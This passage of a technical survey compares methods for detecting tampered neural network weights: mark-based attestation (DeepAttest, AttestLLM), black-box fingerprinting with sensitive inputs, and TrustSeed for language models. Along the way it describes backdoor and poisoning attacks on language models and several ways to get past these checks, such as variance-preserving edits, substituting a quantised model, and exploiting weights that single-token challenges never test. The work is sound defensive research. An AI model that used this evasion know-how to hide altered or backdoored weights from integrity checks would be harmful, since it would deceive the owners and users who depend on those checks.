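For ResNet-18, 5% of the model is about 600 KB. The Raspberry Pi 3A+ from the earlier examples would hash that in about 7 ms, compared with 140 ms for the whole model. If it did this once a second, it would have a 95% chance of finding a single altered block within a minute. The device might use the damaged model many times in that minute, whereas HASHTAG catches a change at the next inference if the change is in one of the layers it checks.

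Random selection is worth using only if the attacker can react to the checks. Rowhammer flips normally stay in place, so a device could check the model in order, 5% at a time, and be certain to find any flip within 20 rounds. But an attacker who can write to memory could restore each part just before it is checked. Random selection prevents this if protected hardware chooses the blocks and the attacker learns the choice too late to restore them.

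Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, give the general formula for a model with n layers, of which the device checks k per round. If an attacker has altered t layers, his chance of escaping r rounds is:

( C(n − t, k) / C(n, k) )ʳ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers out of n. If one layer of a 32-layer language model has been altered and each round checks four layers, the change has a 28/32, or 87.5%, chance of escaping a round. Its chance of escaping every round falls below 5% after 23 rounds. The formula assumes that checking an altered layer always reveals the change. A cryptographic hash meets this assumption for all practical purposes, but some other checks do not.

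An owner could also combine the two approaches by hashing the most sensitive layers at every inference and sampling the rest. This would detect most of the damaging flips immediately and the others eventually.

### DeepAttest: a mark in the weights

*DeepAttest* checks for a hidden mark that an authorised model should contain, instead of looking for changes. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019) designed it for hardware makers who want their devices to run only models they have approved. The maker embeds a mark specific to each device before delivery, and a TEE on the device stops any model in which it can't find the mark.

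The mark encodes a random code, 31 bits long in the tests. The maker writes the code's zeros and ones as −1 and +1, which gives the numbers b₁ to b₃₁, and uses them to combine 31 secret vectors at right angles to each other:

f = b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + … + b₃₁u₃₁

The next step is to make the weights of a chosen layer produce f. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in an image classifier, consists of many filters of the same shape. The maker averages the weights at each position across all the filters. A layer with 64 filters of 576 weights each, for example, gives a list of 576 averages, w. A secret matrix of random numbers, X, turns this list into 31 numbers, Xw. The maker then trains the model a little further, using an extra penalty that pulls Xw towards f:

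total loss = ordinary loss + 0.1 × mean squared difference between f and Xw

A large network has many sets of weights that work about equally well, so training can usually find one that also carries the mark. On four image classifiers, five more passes through the training data changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The marked layers made up 10% to 13% of each model.

To read the mark, the TEE copies the marked layers into its protected memory, averages the weights and multiplies the averages by X. It then measures how strongly the result points in the direction of each secret vector. This gives 31 numbers that should be close to −1 or +1, which the TEE converts back into bits using a threshold. The model may run only if all 31 bits match the stored code.

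#### When the check runs

A static trigger starts a check whenever the operating system detects a request to run a neural network, which catches a model that someone replaced in storage. A dynamic trigger starts further checks while the model is running, either when the operating system reports a change to the memory pages that hold the weights or when a timer in the TEE reaches a set interval.

The device suspends the model during a check. If a bit of the mark is wrong, the TEE stops reading and the device aborts the program. DeepAttest doesn't repair the model or identify the altered weights.

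The timer matters because the attacker may control the operating system, or the system may not notice the change. Rowhammer alters memory cells without an ordinary write, so it is unlikely to trigger the page monitoring. The flipped bits would then stay in use at least until the next timed check. In a later paper, *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design* (2023), the researchers also warn that an attacker can make checks less frequent by slowing the TEE's timer. A side-channel attack, which infers secrets from signs such as timing, could reveal the mark and help an attacker forge it.

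#### What DeepAttest detects

An unmarked model has about a 1 in 2 billion chance of matching a random 31-bit code, so DeepAttest reliably stops an attacker from simply swapping one in. To test smaller changes, Chen, Fu and colleagues added random noise only to the weights of marked layers. This caused errors in the mark even when the noise was fairly weak or affected only part of a layer. They did not test bit-flip attacks or report a detection rate for small edits.

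To make the marked weights harder to avoid, DeepAttest scatters them through memory in an order that the attacker doesn't know. The paper gives a long formula for the chance that someone who overwrites randomly chosen blocks will miss all the marked ones. It simplifies to:

chance of escaping = e^(−λm)

Here λ is the share of blocks that carry the mark and m is the number of blocks the attacker overwrites. With 10% of blocks marked, the attacker has a 90% chance of escaping detection after overwriting one block and a 10% chance after overwriting 23. This is reasonable protection against the insertion of sizeable programs or models, which the system was designed to stop, but it does little against an attack that needs only a single flipped bit.

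#### Overhead

The tests ran on a desktop PC, with Intel's SGX as the TEE on the processor and a simulated TEE on the graphics card. The assumed rate was one check for every 100 images.

| Where the model runs | Where the check runs | Added time, VGG16 | Added time, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | TEE on the CPU | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| GPU | TEE on the GPU (simulated) | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| GPU | TEE on the CPU | 19.1% | 15.7% |

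Across the four models, the check increased running time by an average of 7.2% on the CPU and 4.4% on the GPU with its own TEE. It increased energy use by an average of 4.1% on the CPU and 1.2% on the GPU. The percentages were higher for smaller models because entering the TEE and copying data into it takes a certain amount of time however short the inference is. Running the whole model inside SGX would have taken about 12 times as long as ordinary inference.

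These figures depend on how often the check runs. For VGG16, an overhead of 0.7% with one check per 100 images means that a single check takes about 0.7 times as long as one inference, so checking after every image would add about 70%. For a small model, the overhead fell to 1.1% with one check every 800 images. None of the tests used edge hardware.

### Edits that leave the mark readable

A small edit can pass DeepAttest in several ways. The simplest is to change a layer that carries no mark. About 90% of the model is unmarked and therefore open to any alteration. Page monitoring may detect the edit and trigger a check, but the check reads only the marked layers, where the mark is still intact, so the program continues to run.

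Edits to a marked layer can also pass, because the check uses only averages across filters. If an attacker raises a weight in one filter and lowers the weight at the same position in another by the same amount, neither the average nor the mark changes. The attacker needs to know which layer to edit and how its weights are arranged in memory, but not the secret vectors or the matrix. In the example of 64 filters with 576 weights each, keeping the 576 averages fixed leaves 36,288 of the 36,864 weights free to change.

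Even without this trick, a single altered weight barely moves the mark. Dividing its change by 64 gives the change in the average, and each of the 31 numbers then moves by roughly the same amount, because the entries of X are typically around 1. With a scale of 0.01, as in the earlier 8-bit examples, the effects are:

- A change from 5 to 4 moves each number by about 0.00016.
- A change from 5 to −123 moves each number by about 0.02.
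- Rounding every weight in the layer from full precision to 8 bits moves each number by about 0.009.

The threshold in the tests was 0.85. If the numbers start close to −1 and +1, one of them would have to move by about 0.15 before the TEE misread a bit. All three changes would therefore pass, including a top-bit flip of the kind that can ruin a model. Because the last change would pass, a dishonest host could replace the full-precision model with a cheaper 8-bit version and keep a valid mark. These results are calculated from the published design, and the exact values depend on the size of the layer and how precisely training embedded the mark. Larger changes would be detected. For example, a floating-point weight that jumps from 0.5 to 32,768 would shift the average by 512 and destroy the mark.

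For exact integrity, hashing the marked weights would be better than checking the mark. Once the TEE has copied VGG16's 28.3 MB of marked weights, hashing them at the RockPro64's speed would take about 23 ms and reveal any change in them. With the mark, however, the TEE can approve any model the maker has marked for the device without storing a new reference value for each one, which suits a company controlling what runs on its hardware.

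#### AttestLLM: marks in every layer

AttestLLM adapts the idea to language models with billions of parameters. Zhang and colleagues point out that TrustZone, the usual TEE on ARM devices, has only 10 to 32 MB of secure memory. They set aside more using a hypervisor, which is software that runs beneath the operating system. They report 62 times less latency overhead and 30 times less energy overhead than the best earlier system for this purpose.

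Every layer of the model carries part of the mark, which appears in the layer's output for certain secret inputs. The device stores the activations that should enter each layer, so the TEE can test a layer without running the rest of the model. The TEE tests a few randomly chosen layers each time a set number of tokens (words or parts of words) has passed. The suggested interval is 50 tokens for sensitive uses and 200 to 500 for ordinary conversation. In the earlier example of four layers out of 32, 23 rounds at these intervals would take between 1,150 and 11,500 tokens.

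Reading the mark from a layer's output avoids missing weight changes that cancel out in an average. But the TEE still checks only whether the mark's bits are correct, so an edit too small to change any of them passes even when the altered layer is sampled. The chance of missing such an edit is therefore higher than the sampling formula gives.

AttestLLM separately defends against edits made while the model is running. The hypervisor monitors the model's memory pages and blocks execution if anything modifies them, even if the mark remains readable. This should stop an attacker who adds or replaces part of the model through ordinary memory writes. The defence relies on a trusted operating system to report the changes and, like DeepAttest's page monitoring, would probably not detect a bit flipped by Rowhammer.

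## Test inputs that reveal changed weights: sensitive samples and their successors

DeepAttest and AttestLLM require a TEE on the device, and hashing requires someone trustworthy to read the weights. A customer whose model runs on another company's server often has neither and can only send inputs and read outputs (black-box access).

The outputs can still serve as a fingerprint, with the original model's outputs on a few inputs as the reference values. But many altered models give exactly the same outputs as the original on ordinary inputs. In *VerIDeep*, He, Zhang and Lee (2018) therefore proposed sensitive samples, which are inputs designed so that the model's outputs change strongly when its weights change.

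### Searching for a large gradient

Suppose the model's output for an input x is f(W, x), where W stands for the weights, and someone changes the weights by ΔW. If the change is small:

change in output ≈ gradient × ΔW

The gradient here is that of the output, ∂f/∂W, whereas HASHTAG uses the gradient of the loss. It contains one number for each weight. Multiplying this gradient by the weight changes means multiplying each number by the change in its weight and adding the products.

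The owner can't know ΔW in advance but can choose x. The method looks for an input that makes the gradient large, using this measure of sensitivity:

S(x) = sum of (∂fᵢ/∂wⱼ)² over all outputs i and weights j

If the weights change by independent random amounts, the expected squared change in the output is proportional to S. But an attacker's changes are not random, and their effects on the output for a particular input may cancel out even when S is large.

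The search starts from an ordinary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels in the direction that raises S. It keeps pixel values between 0 and 255, and stops after 1,000 steps or when the image no longer looks enough like the original. In the tests, only the last layer's weights counted towards S. He et al. argued that all existing attacks modify that layer, but a bit-flip attack doesn't have to.

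### Changes that an input can't reveal

A layer with two weights and one output shows why a single input may not be enough to reveal changed weights. The output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the original weights are w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −3.

| Weights | Output for input (2, 0) | Output for input (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, −3 (original) | 10 | 1 |
| 4, −3 | 8 | −1 |
| 5, 125 | 10 | 385 |
| 8, −5 | 16 | 1 |

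The gradient of y with respect to the weights is the input. With the input (2, 0), the second weight has a gradient of zero, so even flipping its top bit, which changes it from −3 to 125, leaves the output at 10. The input (2, 3) reveals that flip but not the last change, because the effects of the two altered weights cancel. Sending both inputs reveals all three changes.

The same thing happens inside a larger network. The last layer's inputs are the activations of the layer before it, and ReLU, a common activation function, turns every negative value into zero. A neuron, the unit that computes one activation, is inactive for an image if its activation is zero. That image can't reveal any change to the weights that multiply the neuron's activation in the next layer. It also can't reveal small changes to the weights leading into the neuron, because a sum that rises from −10 to −7 still becomes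 zero.

He and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing samples that activate different neurons. They generate a pool of 100 or 500 sensitive samples and pick the one that activates the most neurons. They then add the sample that activates the most neurons not yet covered, and repeat until they have enough samples. Checking every combination might give slightly better coverage but would take far too long.

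Ten samples chosen this way for a face-recognition model activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%. Changing only the last-layer weights applied to the other 800 neurons would not alter the model's output on any of the ten samples.

### Detection in tests

The later version of the work, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), reports results for four altered models:

- a face-recognition model with a trojan, a hidden behaviour that made it identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as the same person
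- a traffic-sign classifier retrained to misread Stop signs
- a similar classifier retrained to read Stop signs as a speed limit of 100 km/h
- an image classifier with its weights converted from 32 bits to 8

The service returned only the most likely label, and a test counted as a detection if at least one label differed from the reference.

| Queries | Trojan | Stop sign misread | Stop sign read as speed limit | 8-bit conversion |
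|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.07% | 87.74% | 97.80% | 51.07% |
| 2 | 99.78% | 99.96% | 99.99% | 84.44% |
| 3 | 100.00% | 99.99% | 100.00% | 95.28% |
| 5 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.17% |
| 8 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.96% |

These results are the basis for the paper's claim of more than 99.95% detection with fewer than ten queries. They support it well for the first three models but less well for the 8-bit conversion. In a longer run of 100 million repetitions, detecting that conversion 99.9% of the time took 18 queries, compared with 189 using ordinary images.

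The repetitions appear to have varied the choice of samples, not the altered model. The 99.95% rate therefore means that nearly every choice of samples revealed the changes in these particular models, not that only one altered model in 2,000 would escape detection.

He and colleagues also added random noise to between 0.1% and 80% of the weights in a single-layer face classifier. They detected more than 95% of the alterations when 1% of the weights changed. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, probably much larger than most of the trained weights, so this test doesn't show how well the method detects slight changes. They also didn't test single-bit flips.

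#### Labels, rounded values and probabilities

A service that returns only a label hides most changes in the output. Suppose a weight change shifts the probabilities of two classes from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.51 and 0.49. The label stays the same. If the service also returns probabilities, the change is hidden when they are rounded to one decimal place but visible when they are rounded to two.

The 2018 tests compared several kinds of output. The table gives the detection rates with a single query.

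| What the service returns | Trojan | Stop sign misread | 8-bit conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top label | 94.1% | 87.7% | 50.3% |
| Probability of the top label, two decimals | 99.6% | 88.8% | 49.8% |
| All probabilities, one decimal | 99.8% | 88.8% | 54.1% |
| All probabilities, two decimals | 100% | 88.8% | 71.2% |
| Top three labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The top three labels worked better than rounded probabilities, probably because rounding turns many small probabilities into zero while a ranking still shows which is larger. Unrounded probabilities would reveal more than any of these, but the owner would then need to set a tolerance for comparing them.

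### False positives and deterministic outputs

He and colleagues assume that inference is deterministic, meaning that the same model always gives the same output for the same input. Any difference in output must then come from a change to the model or its software, which is why they guarantee zero false positives.

This assumption can fail when the host changes its hardware or software. Processors round floating-point results, so the order of operations can change the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, because the 1 is rounded away, while 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1. Different chips add up a layer's products in different orders, and a server may also change the order when it processes several requests together. These errors are normally tiny, but they are more likely to change the label of an input chosen because its output changes easily than the label of an ordinary image.

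The risk of a false positive grows with the number of queries. If rounding changes the label for 1% of queries, a five-query check flags an intact model about 5% of the time. An owner can reduce this risk by testing the samples on each kind of hardware the host might use and discarding any that give inconsistent results. The owner also needs new samples after a legitimate update, because the method can't tell an approved change from tampering.

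### Inputs near a decision boundary

When a service returns only labels, the best inputs are those whose labels change easily. *TamperNN* (2019) defines an input as lying on a decision boundary if at least two classes share the highest probability. Even a slight change to the model can then break the tie.

The smaller the weight change, the closer the input must be to the decision boundary for the label to change. If a last-layer weight of 5 with a scale of 0.01, as in the earlier examples, receives an activation of 1, changing it to 4 lowers the score of its class by 0.01. With only two classes in contention, this changes the label only if that class was leading with a probability below 50.25%. Changing the weight to −123 lowers the score by 1.28, which changes the label if the probability was below about 78%. Label-only checks are therefore much better at detecting damaging flips than harmless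 ones.

#### PublicCheck

*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) finds inputs near the boundary without using the model's weights or gradients. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. It disturbs the code until the model labels the rebuilt image differently, which shows roughly where the boundary is. It then generates more images with disturbances of about that size and keeps those that look natural.

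A trusted third party generates the images, stores the correct labels and gives them to users for a single check. Any customer of the service, not just the model's owner, can therefore verify the model.

PublicCheck detected every altered model in its main tests with five queries. The alterations were three kinds of hidden behaviour, similar to the trojan above, and pruning that removed 15% to 24% of the weights but changed accuracy by less than 2%. It needed seven queries if all the test images came from the same class.

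The rates for fewer queries are harder to interpret. A single query detected an average of 59% of the alterations at the default setting. Two independently chosen queries should then detect at most about 83%, but the paper reports 95%, which would require pairs in which one query tends to detect what the other misses. The paper also compares its 98% detection rate for a pruned model, using two queries, with 84.4% for sensitive samples. The 84.4% matches the published rate for 8-bit conversion, so the comparison may mix two kinds of compression.

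#### IBSF

Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (IBSF), look for inputs where more than two classes meet. They start with an ordinary image and adjust its pixels to maximise this quantity for K chosen classes:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K)

This is the part of the output's entropy that comes from those classes. When K is at least 3, it is largest when each class has probability 1/K, so the search makes these classes equally likely.

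An input close to a tie between more classes is more likely to reveal a weight change. If K classes tie exactly and a weight change shifts their scores at random, each is equally likely to end up with the highest score. The chance that the label changes is then (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. Real inputs are only close to a tie, and real changes aren't random, so the measured rates are lower. In one of the hardest tests, the detection rate with a single query rose from 35.7% with two classes to 65.2% with ten. Bai and colleagues also give a proof that sensitivity rises with K, but their measure of sensitivity is still log K when the model doesn't change, so the experiments are better evidence.

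They tested smaller alterations than the earlier papers did:

- flipping the single bit that an attack program judged most damaging
- fine-tuning all layers on one mislabelled image
- fine-tuning only the last layer so that the model misclassified one chosen image

For each kind of alteration, the researchers made ten altered models and tested each 100 times with randomly chosen inputs. With five queries and enough intersecting classes, IBSF detected the alteration in every test. Sensitive samples and PublicCheck sometimes missed the two fine-tuning attacks even with five queries. The bit-flip result applies only to damaging flips, and a random flip would usually be harder to detect.

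#### SDBF

Several of the same researchers published SDBF, or steep-decision-boundary fingerprinting, in 2025. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that SDBF searches for inputs whose leading classes have large, nearly equal scores.

The size of the scores matters because a weight change can have a larger effect on a large score. Two classes each have a probability of 50% whether they both score 2 or both score 20. If an attacker reduces all the weights that produce one class's score by 1%, that score falls by 0.02 when it starts at 2 and by 0.2 when it starts at 20. The input with the larger scores can therefore be further from an exact tie and still change label.

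Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on 270 altered models, covering three network designs and three datasets. The alterations included bit flips, last-layer fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning. The middle column shows how much more often the predicted label changed for the special inputs than for ordinary images, in percentage points. The last column is a rough estimate that treats this difference as the chance of detection per query and assumes the queries are independent.

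| Method | Extra label changes | Estimated detection with five queries |
|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 42 points | 94% |
| IBSF | 39 points | 91% |
| PublicCheck | 22 points | 72% |
| Sensitive samples | 6 points | 26% |

The estimates are biased slightly downward because ordinary images also change label sometimes, and upward because some alterations are much harder to detect than others and extra queries help less with those. The result for sensitive samples comes from a variant that uses only some of the classes, so it may understate how well the original method works. Even so, an owner shouldn't count on five queries to detect every alteration.

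### Inputs that tolerate compression

All these methods flag a quantised model as altered, which is a problem when the owner has allowed a device maker to compress it. *Intrinsic Examples* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes inputs that a model on an edge device should label the same way after reasonable compression but differently after harmful changes.

The method starts from random pixels and adjusts them until the original model assigns a chosen label with high confidence. A more robust version also perturbs the weights at random during the search, so that the label doesn't depend on the weights' exact values. The owner then measures the share of inputs that still get the chosen label on the finished device. When pruning had lowered ordinary test accuracy by about 2%, this share dropped much further.

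The drawback is that a dishonest host could compress the model moderately without permission and still pass.

### Language models: ESF and RESF

A classifier normally gives the same label for the same input, but a language model's tokens are often sampled at random according to their probabilities. An intact language model can therefore give different answers to the same prompt, so a single unexpected answer doesn't prove that the weights have changed.

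The owner can instead repeat a prompt and count the answers. If the original model answers "yes" 60% of the time and an altered one 50%, it takes about 270 repetitions to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error in either direction. With a more sensitive prompt, where the original still answers "yes" 60% of the time but the altered model only 20%, about 14 repetitions are enough.

*DistDNA* (2026) cites two methods from 2025, efficient sensitive fingerprinting (ESF) and regularized-entropy-sensitive fingerprinting (RESF), that use sensitive inputs to detect tampering with language models through black-box access. As its name indicates, RESF also controls entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible outputs. This matters because a prompt with many equally likely continuations is sensitive to weight changes, but the intact model's answers to it are hard to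 predict, a disadvantage that high entropy doesn't have in IBSF.

Some services let the user turn off random sampling, so the model always picks the most likely token. This removes most of the variation, although rounding differences can still change a token when the top two are almost equally likely. Even then, the owner sees only text, which reveals much less about the weights than the activations do.

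### Hosts that try to pass the check

A dishonest host that recognises test inputs could answer them from an untouched copy of the model. To make the inputs harder to spot, He and colleagues keep sensitive samples close to ordinary images, and PublicCheck filters out images that look unnatural. However, Hoque and colleagues found that unusually sensitive inputs are also easier to recognise.

Reusing inputs creates another risk. Bai and colleagues gave 1,000 IBSF inputs to a simulated attacker, who trained the altered model until it labeled them all correctly. Those inputs no longer detected the alteration, but the detection rate for new ones fell by only about 10%. An owner should therefore use each input once and base new ones on different source images.

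### What the checks cost

The verifier has to generate the inputs, which is most of the work. Bai and colleagues measured the time and memory needed per input on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card.

| Model and image size | IBSF | PublicCheck | Sensitive samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.17 s, 0.07 GB | 0.69 s, 0.89 GB | 1.32 s, 0.81 GB |
| ResNet50, 224 × 224 pixels | 3.91 s, 0.82 GB | 17.12 s, 4.21 GB | 141.36 s, 7.06 GB |
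| ViT-L-32, 224 × 224 pixels | 8.41 s, 3.41 GB | 18.12 s, 5.63 GB | 193.21 s, 14.2 GB |

He and colleagues reported an average of 3.2 seconds per sensitive sample in their own tests, so the time depends heavily on the model and the software. Selecting samples that cover many neurons takes longer, because the verifier discards most of the pool. PublicCheck also requires training an autoencoder once. Its claimed cut in generation time from 300 seconds to 1 is for a fast setting that needs up to nine queries for full detection. At the default setting, which needs five, a face image takes 9.1 seconds.

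The test inputs take little storage. An uncompressed 224 × 224 colour image takes about 150 KB and its label a byte or two, so a thousand single-use inputs need about 150 MB, or 3 MB if the images are 32 × 32. The verifier has to keep the exact pixel values because ordinary JPEG compression could move an image away from the decision boundary.

The device runs a few extra inferences but needs no new software or protected memory. Five queries with large images add about 750 KB of traffic. On the Jetson TX2 from the HASHTAG tests, five runs of ResNet-18 on the GPU would take about a second. Hashing the whole model would take about 0.14 seconds, even on a Raspberry Pi 3A+. If the owner can run trusted code on the device, a hash is faster and more thorough.

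## Checking a language model on an edge device through its behaviour: TrustSeed

A language model's text shows little about its weights, but if the device has a TEE, the owner can also check the numbers inside the model. *TrustSeed* (Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses this for attestation. The device runs the model once on a random input, and a trusted server runs its own copy on the same input and checks that the results match.

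TrustSeed is meant for a company that owns many devices, such as portable chatbots that help customers in shops. The attacker may control all the ordinary software on a device and may also have a copy of the original model, but can't read or alter the device's trusted execution environment (TEE).

### The two signals

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. TrustSeed reads two signals at the end of the stack. The last intermediate activations (LIA) are the numbers the final hidden layer produces, and the output distribution (OD) is the set of probabilities the model computes from them. For each token it processes, GPT-2 Medium, one of the models tested, produces 1,024 activations at this layer and 50,257 probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary.

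Both signals can change while the text stays the same. The researchers used RoBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative, so its OD contains only two probabilities. The LIA matters most for a model like this.

TrustSeed hashes the two signals together, so the server can only check for an exact match, and a difference in the last bit of any value counts as tampering.

### A challenge that changes the model

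In ordinary remote attestation, the server sends a random challenge and the device includes it in its digest. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, write the response as:

response = MAC(key, challenge ‖ memory contents)

The symbol ‖ means that the device joins the two pieces of data. Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm explain in *Remote Attestation* (2021) that without a fresh challenge, an attacker could save a valid response before infecting the device and send it again later.

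Adding a challenge to the digest is not enough for TrustSeed, because the inference takes place outside the TEE. GPT-2 Medium has about 355 million weights, or 1.4 GB at four bytes each, far too much for TrustZone's secure memory. An attacker could give the TEE signals saved from the original model, and the TEE would hash them along with the new challenge. TrustSeed therefore uses the challenge to change the model itself:

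1. The server sends a random seed and a random token to the TEE over an encrypted connection.
2. The TEE uses the seed to choose several hundred weights and changes each one slightly. The server makes the same changes to its own copy.
3. The device and the server each run the changed model once on the token.
4. The TEE joins the LIA and the OD, hashes them, signs the hash and sends it to the server.
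5. The server compares this hash with its own, while the TEE undoes the changes so that the device can resume normal use.

If the token were the only challenge, an attacker could run the original model on all 50,257 possible tokens in advance. Storing the activations would take about 200 MB, and the device could compute the probabilities from them when needed. The challenge also includes a 128-bit seed, so there are about 10³⁸ possible versions of the model for each token, far too many to run in advance.

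#### How many weights to change

The researchers measured how much the signals change when the TEE changes between 100 and 2,000 weights. They repeated each test 1,000 times and reported the worst case, the smallest share of output bits that changed. Two unrelated outputs would differ in about 50% of their bits. Changing 100 weights altered about 25% of the bits, and the share levelled off at about 30% from 700 weights onwards.

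To show that an attacker can't guess the result, they calculate the entropy of a bit that flips with probability p = 0.3:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) = 0.88

A value of 1 would mean that the bit is completely unpredictable. The calculation treats all bits alike, but the last digits of a number usually change far more often than its sign, so the true uncertainty is lower than 0.88 per bit. Guessing is still hopeless because the attacker has to get every bit of at least 512 activations right, but an attacker who can see the weight changes doesn't need to guess.

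#### Undoing the changes

TrustSeed adjusts the existing weights instead of overwriting them. Suppose an attacker has changed a weight from 5 to 4 and the seed adds 2 to it. The server's copy then holds 7 and the device's holds 6, so the tampering remains visible. If the TEE overwrote the weight with 7, both copies would hold 7 and the check would not detect the tampering.

Undoing the adjustment may not restore a floating-point weight exactly, because of rounding. In a common 16-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 0.001 and then subtracting 1 gives about 0.00098. Such an error would make an intact model fail the next check. The paper does not specify the arithmetic, but the TEE could avoid the problem by saving the original values, which take up less than 3 KB for 700 weights.

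### Detection in tests

The researchers first flipped the most significant bit of between one and ten randomly chosen weights in RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium, repeating each test 1,000 times. They then tried three kinds of deliberate attack:

- In the bit-flip attack (BFA), they used 30 examples to estimate which weights mattered most and flipped the top bits of those weights.
- In the data poisoning attack (DPA), they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 film reviews. In 10% of these, they inserted a trigger and changed the label to one of their choice.
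- In the weight poisoning attack (WPA), they used 15 examples to edit a small part of the model directly so that it would respond to a trigger.

| Change | Model | Size of the change | Effect on the model | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flip | RoBERTa, GPT-2 Medium | 1 top bit | Not reported | About 70% |
| Random flips | RoBERTa, GPT-2 Medium | 7 top bits | Not reported | 100% |
| BFA | GPT-2 Medium | 1 top bit | Perplexity rises from 37.7 to 7.32 × 10⁴⁴ | Detected |
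| BFA | RoBERTa | 3 top bits | Accuracy falls from 94% to 50% | Detected |
| DPA | RoBERTa, GPT-2 Medium | Fine-tuning | All inputs with the trigger get the attacker's label | Detected |
| WPA | GPT-2 XL | 2% of the weights, or about 30 million | All inputs with the trigger get the attacker's label | Detected |

The two poisoning attacks left accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, so an accuracy test would have missed them. They are still easy to detect with an exact comparison, because they change so many weights. The paper reports that TrustSeed detected every deliberate attack but does not give the number of times each one was repeated, so we can't calculate a detection rate from these results.

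The smallest change tested is a single flip of one weight's top bit. In an integer weight, this is the largest change that one flip can make. In a floating-point weight, the top bit is the sign, so the flip would turn 0.05 into −0.05. The paper does not specify the weight format. It does not test flips in lower bits, such as one that changes 5 to 4, which a full hash would always detect.

The abstract's claim that TrustSeed reliably detects single-bit changes applies to flips chosen to ruin the model. TrustSeed missed about three in ten random flips. Its perfect result with seven flips is expected at this miss rate. If each flip independently goes undetected with probability 0.3, all seven go undetected with probability 0.3⁷, or about 1 in 5,000, so a thousand trials would probably not include such a case.

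### Weights that an input leaves untested

If the device and server compute in exactly the same way, a mismatch between the hashes shows that something differs. The hashes can still match when some weights have changed, because some weights have no effect on the signals for a particular input.

The embedding table is the clearest example. It contains one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and the model reads only the rows for the tokens in its input. In the smaller standard version of RoBERTa, this table holds about 31% of all the weights, and a check with one random token would leave almost all of it unread. If an attacker put a backdoor in the row for one rare trigger word, the check would have only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of reading that row. GPT-2 is less exposed because it also uses the table to compute its output probabilities, so a changed row would usually change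 the OD even though the LIA stayed the same.

A check can also miss changes in attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. Two sets of weights, called query and key weights, determine how much each token attends to the others. If the input is a single token, it can only attend to itself, so the query and key weights don't affect the result. These weights make up about 14% of GPT-2 Medium, and a check with one token and no added markers could not detect changes to them. These gaps follow from the design of the models and could account for some of the missed random flips.

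Rounding can also hide a change. Between 16 and 32, the 16-bit format in the earlier example can store only multiples of 1/64. If changing a weight from 5 to 4 lowers a sum from 20 to 19.995, the stored result is still 20, and the change goes undetected unless it also affects the signals by another route.

Repeating the check helps only if the new inputs test weights that the earlier ones missed. If each check had an independent 70% chance of detecting a flip, three checks would detect it about 97% of the time. But single-token checks would never test GPT-2's query and key weights, however many were run. Longer random inputs would test those weights and more of the embedding table, but would require more computation on both the device and the server.

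### Time, memory and traffic

For comparison, Alsharkawy and colleagues timed hashing the whole model with PReFeR, an existing attestation protocol. They used two embedded GPU boards and what they call a high-performance system, a desktop-class machine with an AMD Ryzen 9 5900X processor and an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card.

| System | Model | Time for full hash, relative to TrustSeed |
|---|---|---|
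| Jetson Orin Nano | RoBERTa | 11 times as long |
| Jetson Orin Nano | GPT-2 Medium | 7 times as long |
| Jetson AGX Orin | RoBERTa | 11.6 times as long |
| Jetson AGX Orin | GPT-2 XL | 30 times as long |
| Ryzen 9 and RTX 3090 | RoBERTa | 41 times as long |
| Ryzen 9 and RTX 3090 | GPT-2 XL | 127 times as long |

The paper's headline speedup of 127 times comes from the desktop-class machine. On the edge boards, TrustSeed was 7 to 30 times faster than a full hash. GPT-2 XL has about 1.6 billion weights, or 6.4 GB at four bytes each. As a rough estimate, if the AGX Orin hashed at the RockPro64's speed of 1.2 GB/s, the full hash would take about 5 seconds and TrustSeed less than 0.2 seconds.

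For ResNet-18, hashing the model was faster than running a few test images. TrustSeed gets the opposite result because language models do much less computation per weight for each token. ResNet-18 does about 1.8 billion multiplications for one image, or roughly 150 per weight. A language model does about one multiplication per weight to process a single token, and a GPU can do many of these at once.

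TrustSeed's advantage also depends on whether the competing hash runs on the CPU or the GPU. The researchers attribute the larger ratios on the desktop-class machine to the GPU running inference in parallel, which suggests that the hash did not benefit from the GPU. Sentry's GPU version of SHA-256 was up to 30 times faster than hashing on a CPU. A similar gain here would reduce the ratio from 127 to about 4. Hashing on the GPU would require trust in the GPU's control software, but TrustSeed's inference already requires that trust.

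The paper gives no figures for memory or traffic. The messages should be small, since a seed, a token, a hash and a signature fit in a few hundred bytes. For GPT-2 Medium, the two signals take about 205 KB in the TEE at four bytes per value. The server has to keep a full copy of the model and run it once for every new challenge. If 10,000 devices each ran one check per hour, the server would need to run about three inferences per second.

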